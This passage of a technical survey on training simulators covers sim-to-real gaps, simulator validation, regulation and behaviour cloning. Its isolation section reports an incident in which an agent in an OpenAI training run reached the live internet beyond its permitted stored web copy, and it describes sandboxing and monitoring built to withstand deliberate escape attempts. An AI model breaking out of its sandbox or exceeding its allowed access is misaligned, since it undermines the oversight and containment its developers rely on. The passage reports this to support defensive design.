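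Hybrid models, which combine physics equations with a neural network, are useful when the equations have the wrong form and tuning their parameters can't fix them. The survey describes a network that adds missing forces and torques to an aerodynamic model of a fast quadrotor, and another that corrects a model of a soft pneumatic arm. The equations still cover most of the physics, so the network has less to learn.

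Replaying a recording reproduces a real event accurately until the controller acts differently from the recording. *X-World 1.6* can expand a dashcam clip into seven synchronised camera views, but the traffic still follows the recording. In its interactive mode, it generates new images as the driving software steers.

That freedom brings new kinds of error. The video model compresses four frames into one unit, which could blend a red light with the green one that follows it, so the developers had to add a separate component for traffic lights. The model also generates plausible scenery for whatever its reference images don't show. Errors in early frames affect later ones too. Each time the interval between two frames doubles, a vehicle's measured similarity to its earlier appearance falls by 0.0228, compared with 0.0257 in the previous version. The drift is only about 11% slower, so long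 runs remain a weakness.

People are especially hard to simulate. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, robot simulators usually represent them as simple agents with preset movements, which a controller can exploit. A language model playing a customer can behave in more varied ways, but it may be more patient or easier to persuade than a real customer. An agent trained against it could learn arguments that work only on language models.

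Ordinary code is usually safer than a language model for simulating tools. In Uber's gym, a simulated refund updates the order in a database and adds an entry to the customer's ticket. A language model simulating the same tool could confirm the refund and later report that the order had not been refunded. A sensible design keeps the facts in the database and uses a language model to generate the customer's words.

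### How much detail the equations need

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) tested how much performance a controller loses when it is trained on a simpler model. The controller had to balance a 33 cm pendulum on a laboratory cart by moving the cart along a track. They trained one neural network on a detailed model of the cart and pendulum, and another on a linear model that ignores friction and some of the rotational energy and assumes the pendulum stays nearly upright. Both networks had the same structure and earned one point for each hundredth of a second in which the pendulum stayed within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre.

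Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation. The one trained on the linear model also succeeded when Xu and Tran ran it on the detailed model. Its movements were almost the same, although the cart went slightly past its 0.2-metre limit.

Five runs of each controller were recorded on the real equipment. The controller trained on the linear model failed in three. The pendulum fell within five seconds in one, and the cart left the track in the other two, after about four seconds and almost 30 seconds. In the remaining two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The controller trained on the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

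A wider set of simulated starting states would have given some warning. Xu and Tran tried 80,979 of them, running each for 40 seconds.

| Trained on | Simulated on | Starting states stabilised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

Xu and Tran concentrated the starting states around ones that had already worked, and the percentages depend on that choice. The comparison between rows is more informative than any single percentage.

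Xu and Tran suspect that the missing friction on the cart was one of the main causes. With no controller running, the neglected values had little effect on the motion, so leaving them out seemed reasonable. But cart friction became the fifth most influential of twelve values under the controller trained on the linear model, and ranked ninth under the other controller. Which details matter therefore depends on the controller, so a designer can't identify them from the plant alone and has to check again after training.

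The experiment tested only one controller per model, with five runs of each controller, and the models differed in several ways. It supports the claim that a poor model can produce a controller that works only in simulation, but it can't isolate the effect of friction.

### Causes of the reality gap

Missing friction is an error in dynamics, the way the plant moves from one state to the next. Aljalbout and colleagues also trace the gap between simulation and reality to perception, actuation and the design of the whole system, and match causes with the symptoms they produce on a real robot.

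| Area | Cause | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Wrong values for mass, friction and so on | Movements overshoot or fall short |
| Dynamics | Simplified contact between objects | Objects slip from the robot's grip |
| Dynamics | No drop in battery voltage | Motors deliver too little torque |
| Dynamics | No wear or heating | Performance drifts, or the robot vibrates |
| Perception | Missing lens distortion and other sensor effects | Observations look unlike those in training |
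| Perception | Noise that is too simple | The controller fails under real noise |
| Perception | Scenes that are too plain | The robot misses objects or gets lost |
| Actuation | Idealised motors | Movements are jerky, late or unstable, especially at speed |
| Actuation | Missing filters in the motor's own controller | Commands don't produce the expected motion |
| System design | Perfect communication | The robot freezes, slows down or makes jerky fallback movements |
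| System design | Missing safety mechanisms | The controller responds badly when one intervenes |
| System design | Rewards or resets that are impossible in reality | Real results differ strongly from simulated ones |
| System design | Different control rates or numerical methods | The controller becomes unstable |

The symptom narrows the search but doesn't always identify the cause. With a multiplier of 5 and no delay, a k of 0.8 makes the hall settle at 25.3 °C instead of 25. A late reading makes the temperature swing every 30 minutes, but an unexpectedly powerful chiller, with a k of 2, also makes it swing, every ten minutes. An engineer who looked only for swings could therefore investigate the thermometer when the chiller is at fault.

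Aljalbout and colleagues stress that closing the gap between simulation and reality completely is neither possible nor necessary. A controller can still work on the real plant if it tolerates the remaining differences, for example because it trained in a gym whose parameters varied. Deciding which differences matter requires measurements from the real plant.

### Faults, seeds and saved states

The gym should inject faults at random times without signalling them to the controller. Uber's gym includes deliberate failures, missing data and ambiguous tool responses. A fault is useful only if the rest of the simulation is realistic enough for the controller to tell the fault from normal operation. For example, a controller with memory can learn to treat a thermometer as faulty when its reading never changes. This doesn't work if the gym simulates healthy thermometers without noise in a hall with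 a stable temperature, because their readings don't change either.

A random seed determines the gym's sequence of random numbers, so the same seed reproduces the same heat loads and faults. Testing controllers on the same seeds means that far fewer simulated days are needed to compare them. Suppose daily scores have a standard deviation of 5, mostly because the heat load varies, but the difference between two controllers on the same day has a standard deviation of only 1. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of 0.5, a tester needs four days if both controllers run on the same days, or 200 days per controller if they run on separate days. *X-World 1.6* likewise compares versions on the same scenes and seeds.

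Each source of randomness needs its own sequence of random numbers. If the controller and the plant share a sequence, one additional draw by the controller changes every later heat load, so two controllers tested with the same seed can face different conditions. Training should also use many seeds, since a controller can adapt to the peculiarities of one.

Saved states let a run resume from any point. A trainer can save the hall at 26.9 °C with a clogged filter, then try all five commands from there. The file must contain everything that affects the rest of the run: the temperature, k, the heat load, readings still in transit, the position in each random sequence and the controller's memory. To check this, the trainer can resume the same state twice with the same commands. If the results differ, the file is missing something.

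Saved states can also be unrealistic. Aljalbout and colleagues warn about resets that place objects at exact positions with preset speeds, because no real run starts that way. Saving states that earlier runs reached is safer. A controller with memory also needs some history before the difficult moment, so tests in *X-World 1.6* begin with recording from before the event of interest.

For software agents, a reset has to restore every database and file the agent can change. Uber's gym runs each episode in a separate container (a self-contained software environment) and discards it afterwards, so a refund from one episode cannot appear in the next.

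### Isolation from live systems

If the hall's gym holds the address and password of the real cooling system, one configuration mistake could send a random "off" command to real servers. A support agent's gym could issue real refunds in the same way. A live connection also makes results harder to reproduce, because *reset* cannot restore the outside world.

The gym should have no path to live systems. It should use simulated services, contain no working passwords for real ones, and run on a network that blocks outside connections. Engineers can copy logs into the gym, but they should move the trained controller out only through the release process.

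For a cooling controller, isolating the simulated environment mainly prevents accidents. A capable language-model agent may try to escape, so its isolation has to withstand deliberate attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set a useful standard: breaching a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

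On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the public internet. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company's safety argument had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

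Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

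OpenAI ended internet access for frontier models during training in October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now use a stored version of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The company set out the wider policy in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, training runs behind three layers of isolation, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output from a central control within 35 seconds, and the output stops if that control fails.

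Like other forms of replay, a stored web doesn't respond to what the agent does, and it lacks any page that nobody saved. Agents trained on it may therefore handle live websites less well at first. Engineers can reduce that gap by adding pages and simulated services, which is easier than undoing an agent's actions on somebody else's system.

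## Checking the simulator against the real system

A gym can include every condition on its designer's list and still respond to commands incorrectly. Engineers can check for this by comparing the gym's results with the real plant's at four levels: the next step, a whole run, a controller's total score, and the ranking of several controllers. A gym can do well at one level and badly at another.

### From one step to a ranking

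The simplest check is the one-step prediction error. An engineer takes a state and a command from the real log, has the gym calculate the next state, and measures how far that prediction is from the next state in the log. Suppose the server hall's gym assumes that the cooling efficiency, k, is 1, but a clogged filter has cut the real value to 0.8. At 25 °C and a command of 6, the gym predicts 25.00 °C and the real hall reaches 25.24 °C, an error of 0.24 °C. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics part of the reality gap as an average of such errors over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. An engineer can learn little from that average about the gym's accuracy in states that only a new controller would reach.

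Errors over a whole run can be much larger than one-step errors. Suppose the engineer replays in the gym the commands that the feedback rule, u = 6 + (T − 25), gave in the real hall during its first hour. The gym ends at 23.04 °C and the real hall at 26.31 °C, because the one-step errors all have the same sign and add up to 3.27 °C. If the feedback rule chooses its own commands inside the gym, the simulated temperature stays at 25 °C and the difference is 1.31 °C. Replaying commands tests the plant model more strictly, while letting the controller react measures the gym's error for that controller.

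A model that does well over short runs can still fail over long ones. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), IRASim, an older model that generates video of a robot from its commands, did reasonably well over short runs but degraded badly over 20 seconds.

The performance gap compares scores instead of states. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as the absolute difference between a controller's expected return in simulation and in reality. In the hall, with a discount factor of 0.9, the scores are:

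| Starting temperature | Controller | Score in the gym | Score in the real hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | Fixed command | 0 | −24 |
| 25 °C | Feedback rule | 0 | −9.8 |
| 26 °C | Fixed command | −10 | −34 |
| 26 °C | Feedback rule | −2.9 | −13.3 |

From 26 °C, the gym ranks the two controllers correctly, although both of its scores are far too high. The correct ranking is enough for an operator choosing between the two, but showing that the hall stays below 27 °C requires accurate temperatures.

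### What a small one-step error guarantees

A theorem known as the simulation lemma turns a one-step error into a limit on the performance gap. It goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in the late 1990s. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the gym calculates rewards correctly. Let e be the largest error in the gym's next-state probabilities for any state and action, in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that gym and plant give to the same event. Then, for every policy and starting state,

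|V(gym) − V(real)| ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

The proof starts from the fact that no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). One wrong prediction therefore changes the expected value of the next state by at most e/(1 − γ), which discounting reduces to γe/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, so the discounted errors add up to at most γe/(1 − γ)².

With γ at 0.9 and e at 0.01, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is useful. Raising γ to 0.99 with the same e raises the limit to 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma then guarantees almost nothing.

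The formula overstates the worst-case error, but the true worst case is still large. Suppose a plant earns 1 point per step until it breaks down permanently, with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. A gym that leaves out breakdowns predicts 99% of the steps correctly but values the plant at 100, when its real value is about 50.

Total variation also ignores how close a prediction is. Because the hall's equation has no randomness, a prediction of 25.00 °C when the hall reaches 25.24 °C gets the maximum error (e = 1), as would a prediction off by a thousandth of a degree. Other versions of the lemma measure the error in degrees, but they need a limit on how sharply the value changes with temperature. Nobody can measure e for every state and action, so engineers need paired trials, which run the same controllers in the gym and on the real plant from matching starting states.

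### Three measures of agreement

Many recent paired trials come from robotics. The controllers are usually vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, describe a system that builds simulated scenes from video of real ones. They compared it with an earlier system of this kind, which Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PolaRiS*. On a task that involved serving fruit, five models had these success rates:

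| Model | Real robot | SimFoundry | PolaRiS |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 72% | 80% | 28% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4% | 20% | 24% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 40% | 32% | 4% |
| DreamZero | 8% | 12% | 4% |

**Pearson correlation**, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. For real scores x and simulated scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

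The Pearson correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. It is 0.96 for SimFoundry and 0.48 for PolaRiS.

**Spearman rank correlation**, ρ, applies the same formula to the ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. SimFoundry swaps DreamZero and GR00T N1.6, so two models are off by one rank and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. For PolaRiS, where three models tie at 4%, it is about 0.45.

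**Mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV) measures how serious a simulator's ranking errors are. Each model's score is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any model that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. MMRV is the average of these scores, so zero is best. SimFoundry swaps two models that are only 4 points apart in reality, so its MMRV is (0.04 + 0.04)/5 = 0.016. PolaRiS ranks GR00T N1.7 below GR00T N1.6, although N1.7 is 36 points better on the real robot. This and its other ranking errors give PolaRiS an MMRV of 0.288.

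All three measures can miss a large error in the simulated scores. Three models that stacked dishes had success rates of 100%, 100% and 40% on the real robot, but 34%, 64% and 0% in SimFoundry's simulation. These results still give a perfect MMRV of zero and an r of 0.88.

The number and choice of controllers also matter. With three controllers, the correlation r must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with five it must exceed 0.88. A wide range of ability also raises the correlation, because even a crude gym can distinguish a very good controller from a very bad one. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima et al., 2026) included a third type of policy in its comparison to cover a wider range of performance. That is reasonable, but a high correlation across such a range doesn't show that the gym can distinguish between two good candidates.

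### One robot, three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compares three existing simulators, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, with the same real robot. The researchers set up nine tabletop tasks, such as moving, rotating and opening objects, and matched them in the simulators. They tested five models: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7.

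Each model had to cope with four kinds of change: in the lighting or image quality, in the layout of the objects, in the wording of the instruction, and in the object itself, which could be one it had not seen before. The study used 20 simulated runs and five real runs for each combination of model, task and change, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. These are the rank correlations with the real robot:

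| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects | Average ρ | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER has no setting for new objects, so its averages cover three kinds of change. It also lacks the two rotation tasks.

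The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked the models in the same order as the real robot when the instructions changed, but its ranking under visual changes had no relation to the real robot's. The simulators differed less in picking the best model than in ranking all five. On the real robot, GR00T N1.7 came first under visual changes and π0.5 came first under the other three types of change. VLA-Arena and REALM each picked the right winner in three cases out of four, and SIMPLER in two out of three.

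Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the real trials. Across nine tasks, each model had about 45 real runs per kind of change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The trials could therefore rank two similar models in the wrong order, and a perfect simulator would not always match their ranking. Even a simulator that ranked five models at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, though its average over four kinds of change would rarely be that high.

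The researchers attribute the differences to how realistic each simulator is. Mismatched objects could also be a cause, so they took the worst-matched task, putting a banana in a box, and replaced the banana in REALM with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the models did not, which makes mismatched objects a less likely cause, at least for that task. But the simulators differ in both physics engine and graphics, so we can't tell from this study which kind of realism matters most.

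#### Whether the models fail in the same way

A simulator could rank controllers correctly while exposing the wrong weaknesses. To test this, the researchers calculated how sensitive each model was to each kind of change:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

"Best" and "worst" refer to the same model's results across the kinds of change. If a model succeeds in 80% of runs under visual changes, 70% with new wording, 60% with a new layout and 40% with new objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The averages over the five models were:

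| | Vision | Language | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | – |

Only REALM gives the same order of harm as the real robot, though it makes new wording look about twice as harmful as it is. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on layout first, even though new objects cause more trouble in reality. The simulators that ranked the models more accurately also had more realistic sensitivities, but that pattern comes from only three simulators.

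The test shows which changes hurt a model, but not why it fails. A robot could drop a new object in the simulator because the simulated friction is wrong, and in reality because the camera measures the object's shape incorrectly. The test would still find the same sensitivity to new objects in both. Checking whether the causes match requires comparing individual failures.

#### Adapting the models to the simulator

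A model trained on real images may fail in a simulator because the images look artificial. The researchers therefore gave the models a little extra training on demonstrations recorded in REALM. After this, the average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

Additional training worked best with ten demonstrations per task. With 20, the models' sensitivities matched the real robot's less well than with no additional training, perhaps because the models had memorised the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as new wording. An operator needs real results to tell which amount is right. Additional training also means that the simulator tests an adapted copy of the controller, so a good result is only indirect evidence about the original.

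### Why other studies report higher agreement

Several other systems have reported correlations of 0.9 or more.

| System tested | Reported by | Controllers | Average r | Adapted to the simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | Jain and colleagues | 4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| PolaRiS | Ranawaka and colleagues | 3 to 5 per task | 0.31 | No |
| SimFoundry | Ranawaka and colleagues | 3 to 5 per task | 0.91 | No |
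| RoboWorld | Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 0.99 | No |
| DREAM | Sato and colleagues | 3 | 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks | No |

The two results for PolaRiS come from different procedures, so they need not conflict. Jain and colleagues first trained every model for 1,000 steps on about 350 simulated demonstrations, none of them from the test scenes. The correlation was then at least 0.81 in each of six scenes. Without this training, they found, the correlation was too low to rank the models accurately. Ranawaka and colleagues skipped the training for both systems, so their result partly confirms that finding. Their average for PolaRiS leaves out one of the seven tasks because every model scored zero on it in PolaRiS, and r is undefined when all the simulated scores are equal.

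PolaRiS is still useful, but its agreement with real-world results depends on adapting the models. SimFoundry's result is more convincing for testing an unchanged controller. However, it comes from SimFoundry's own developers, and three of their seven tasks had only three models each.

Jain and colleagues also tried easier substitutes for a realistic simulator. One was an open-loop test, which measured the error between a model's actions and those in recorded demonstrations. It predicted real performance poorly. Another was Libero, a popular set of simulated tasks. Nearly all the models scored between 90% and 95% on it, so it couldn't distinguish those that did well on the real robot from those that did badly.

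RoboWorld uses a neural network instead of a physics engine to generate the camera images that follow each action. A language model, GPT-4o, then scores the resulting video from 0 to 5. Jeon and colleagues started 4,186 of these runs from the first images of real trials and compared the scores with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots. The rank correlation was 0.970.

The individual scores were less reliable. In about 100 sampled runs, GPT-4o scored roughly one point higher than human judges, and it sometimes marked runs as successful when nothing in the scene had moved. Adding a point to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correlation can be excellent even when the scores are too high. The generated objects also tended to fall apart or change shape after the robot touched them, so RoboWorld is a poor test of how a robot handles contact.

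#### Controllers trained in the gym

For anyone who wants to train in a gym, a more important limit of the comparisons so far is that their controllers learned mainly from real data. Those controllers had little opportunity to exploit a simulator's mistakes, whereas a controller trained in the gym has had that opportunity in every episode.

Ranawaka and colleagues also trained policies for a two-armed robot entirely on simulated demonstrations. When training used only the original reconstructed objects, the policy for putting a pot on a stove succeeded in 85% of simulated runs and 91% of real ones. The figures were 83% and 39% for stacking dishes, and 97% and 0% for throwing away trash. The same system had achieved an average correlation of 0.91 when the policies were trained on real data. Engineers should therefore repeat the paired trials with controllers trained in the gym, including some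 from late in training.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Some simulators consistently understate a controller's performance. Sato and colleagues ran three policies on two tasks, and the simulator ranked the policies correctly on both. Its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, except for one policy whose rates were equal. Each policy had 15 runs per task, so these gaps amount to only one or two runs, and the size of the bias is uncertain.

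Simulators can also overstate how well a policy performs on the real system. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested policies in a learned video model and on a real robot. On three of four tasks, the policies tended to score slightly higher in the video model. The starting positions came from the range the model was trained on, so the bias could be larger outside that range.

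The direction of the bias can even change within one simulator. SimFoundry understated how well all three models stacked dishes, but on a table-clearing task it overstated GR00T N1.7's success rate, at 28% against a real rate of 8%. So an operator can't measure the bias on one task and subtract it from the results on every other task.

An operator can estimate the gym's error on a given task by pairing gym runs with real ones. Suppose a controller succeeds in 90% of 1,000 gym runs. The operator then carries out 50 paired runs, and in four of them the controller succeeds in the gym but fails on the real plant. The other 46 pairs agree. The gym therefore overestimates the success rate by about 8 points, so the best estimate of the real rate is 82%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Without the gym, the operator would need about 95 real runs for the same precision. The gym saves fewer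 real runs when it disagrees with the plant more often, because each disagreement adds uncertainty to the correction.

It is more important to detect overestimates of a controller's performance before release than underestimates, because an overestimate may lead an operator to release a dangerous controller, while an underestimate may lead them to reject a good one.

### What regulators accept

Regulators need to know whether a particular product is safe enough, and they can't determine that from a ranking of controllers. They have accepted simulators for limited purposes, with conditions on how manufacturers use them.

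The best-known example is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. It calculates how meals and insulin change a patient's blood glucose, and engineers use it to test controllers for insulin pumps. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers. Its 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) respond differently to the same dose of insulin.

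The acceptance allowed tests on the simulator's virtual patients to replace animal trials, so a controller that did well on them could move on to human trials. The simulator therefore had to be a good alternative to animal trials, a much lower standard than predicting the result of a human trial. Its developers have continued to correct it, improving the response to low blood glucose in a 2013 version and adding changes in insulin sensitivity over the day in a 2018 version.

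Under the FDA's November 2023 general guidance on computer models in medical device applications, a manufacturer first states which question the model will help answer and what role it will play. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence, such as experiments under conditions close to the intended use. The guidance covers models built on physical or physiological equations and excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a gym that consists only of a learned video model.

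United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and took effect in 2021, allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for situations that are difficult to reproduce on a test track or public road. Manufacturers must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the situation in question, and how its results compare with physical tests.

The UN's guidelines for testing automated driving, known as the New Assessment/Test Method, contain a fuller credibility assessment. It has five parts:

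- capability: what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: the training its users need, and how well the organisation manages its use
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive

The robotics studies mostly measure accuracy. A manufacturer could report a correlation of 0.99 and still fail the assessment, for example because nobody recorded which version of the simulator produced the results, or because the paired tests took place in dry weather and the car will also drive in rain. The second problem would also arise with the server hall's gym if engineers compared it with the real hall only at heat loads up to 8 and the operator then installed machines that raised the load to 10.

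## Generating the training episodes

A gym contains no data until a controller acts in it. The behaviour policy, which chooses the actions during data collection, largely determines which states and actions the dataset covers. Engineers who train a controller on a real plant's log are limited to the policy that ran the plant, but in a gym they can use several policies, including ones that nobody would run on real servers.

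### Choosing behaviour policies

Suppose the server hall's usual controller follows the feedback rule u = 6 + (T − 25), and disturbances are so small that the temperature stays between 24.7 and 25.3 °C. A year's log has 105,120 steps, and every command in it lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The hall never reaches 26.8 °C in the log, so the log has no example of how to bring it back from there.

Two imitators could reproduce this log perfectly, even if one extends the rule's straight line and commands 7.8 at 26.8 °C while the other commands 6.3 at every temperature above 25.3 °C. Another year of the same log would not distinguish them. If a clogged filter cuts k to 0.8 and the hall reaches 26.8 °C, the straight-line imitator cools the hall slightly, to 26.75 °C, while the flat one lets it warm to 26.99 °C and then past the 27 °C limit.

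| Behaviour policy | What it adds to coverage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | Normal operation | Recovery from any state that it prevents |
| Expert | Good commands, including recoveries if episodes start in trouble | The effects of bad commands |
| Noisy version of either | Small deviations and their correction | States that take several mistakes to reach |
| Deliberately poor controller | Overheating and its causes | Good commands in normal states |

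Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the feedback rule's command spreads the temperature by only 0.33 °C, because the rule keeps correcting the deviations. The hall would then reach 26.8 °C less than once a century. Noise three times as large puts the hall above 26.8 °C on roughly 3% of steps, but also above 27 °C on roughly 2%, which is acceptable only in a gym. The simplest way to get data at 26.8 °C is to start some episodes there.

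A dataset of mixed quality can be more useful than its best episodes alone. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) describes "stitching", in which an algorithm trained on one run from A to B and another from B to C learns how to get from A to C. But poor data can mislead an imitation learner, which copies bad actions as readily as good ones. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) add easily collected runs by novices and half-trained agents to expert demonstrations. A second network estimates how closely each recorded action resembles an expert's, and the imitation learner gives more weight to actions that score well.

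When noise is added to the expert's actions, the log should contain each action both with and without the noise. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) execute the expert's action plus noise in some runs but record the action without it. On a simulated running robot, imitators trained on these clean actions improved as the noise grew, while those trained on the noisy actions performed very badly at high noise levels. An algorithm that learns what actions do needs the noisy action, because that is the one that produced the next state.

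### Oversampling rare conditions

Engineers can also change how often each condition occurs. In the earlier example, the thermometer sticks on one real day in 1,000 but on one simulated day in ten. In 10,000 simulated days, it therefore sticks on about 1,000 days instead of about ten. If a controller fails on half of those days, the standard error of its estimated failure rate on such days drops from 16 percentage points to 1.6.

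To correct for the oversampling, the trainer gives each episode the weight

w = p / q

where p is the condition's frequency in service and q is its frequency in the gym. A day with a stuck thermometer gets 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and any other day gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11.

Leaving the weights out can distort training as well as test results. Suppose the reading stays constant for an hour on every day with a stuck thermometer and on 1% of other days. A constant reading then means a 92% chance of a fault in the unweighted data, but a 9% chance in the real hall. A controller with memory that learned from the unweighted data would treat ten false alarms as faults for every real fault. If missing a real fault is much worse than a false alarm, the engineer should include that in the safety cost, where an operator can see and change it, rather than in the sampling.

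The same formula works for starting states. If 1% of real days start above 26.5 °C and 20% of episodes do, those episodes get a weight of 0.05. The formula doesn't work for hand-picked states whose real frequency is unknown, so results from those states need to be reported separately. Weighting also can't correct for conditions that the gym never sampled.

### Branching

An ordinary log shows what followed the action that the behaviour policy took, and nothing about the alternatives. With the gym's saved states, a trainer can try them all, a technique known as branching. Here are the results for a hall at 26.8 °C with k at 0.8, if the feedback rule takes over after the listed command:

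| Command | Next temperature | Steps above 27 °C | Discounted return (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.00 °C | 7 | −21.2 |
| 3 | 27.52 °C | 5 | −19.2 |
| 6 | 27.04 °C | 1 | −17.2 |
| 9 | 26.56 °C | 0 | −15.3 |
| 12 | 26.08 °C | 0 | −13.3 |

A log would contain at most one of these rows. The full table shows that a command of 6, which is right for a clean filter at 25 °C, breaks the limit here. The last column is Q(s, a) for the feedback rule. The trainer measured these values directly instead of estimating them from other states.

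Every branch should use the same seed, as in any comparison of controllers. If the plant is noisy, the trainer also needs to repeat the whole set with several seeds and average the results.

Branching at every step quickly becomes impractical, because five commands at each of twelve steps produce 244 million different versions of the hour. Branching once and then following a single rule takes only 60 simulated steps, so a trainer can do it from many saved states. The most useful states are those near a limit or where two good controllers choose different commands.

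Some simulators can't save their state. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that stores each episode's random seed. With these simulators, a trainer could use the seed to replay an episode up to the chosen step and change the action there. Replaying is slower than restoring a saved state, and it fails if the simulator gives different results for the same seed.

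Branching also relies heavily on the gym's accuracy. If the gym uses a k of 1, it will show a command of 6 holding the hall at 26.8 °C. Only one command can be tested in the real hall at a time, so an error in the other four rows may go unnoticed.

Branching shows how each alternative to an expert's action would turn out, which a demonstration alone does not. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) developed an imitation method that uses the costs of actions. Researchers have applied branching itself to controllers that oversee language-model agents.

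### How small errors compound

The simplest way to learn from an expert's episodes is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action from each observation. A model that predicts these actions well can still control the plant badly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, explained that the imitator's actions affect its later observations, so one mistake can lead to states that the expert never visited.

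Suppose an episode has T steps and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. In states from the expert's episodes, the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability e₁ at step 1, e₂ at step 2 and so on. These probabilities average e.

- Until its first mistake, the imitator visits the same states as the expert and has the same costs.
- The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most eₜ.
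- From then on, it can lose up to 1 point on every step, which is at most T points in total.

Adding up the possible times of the first mistake gives

extra cost ≤ T (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = T²e

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, which is the highest cost an episode can have. If the errors were independent and each affected only its own step, the expected cost would be Te = 1.

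In the worst case, an imitator with an average error rate of 1% loses all 100 points. This happens if it always gets the first step of a 100-step episode wrong and cannot recover, even if it copies the expert perfectly otherwise. If the errors are spread evenly over the episode and it still cannot recover from them, it loses about 37 points on average.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that the bound can grow in proportion to T instead of T². This requires training the imitator with logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. The expert must also be deterministic, the same policy must apply at every step, and the set of policies the algorithm can learn must include the expert's. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse.

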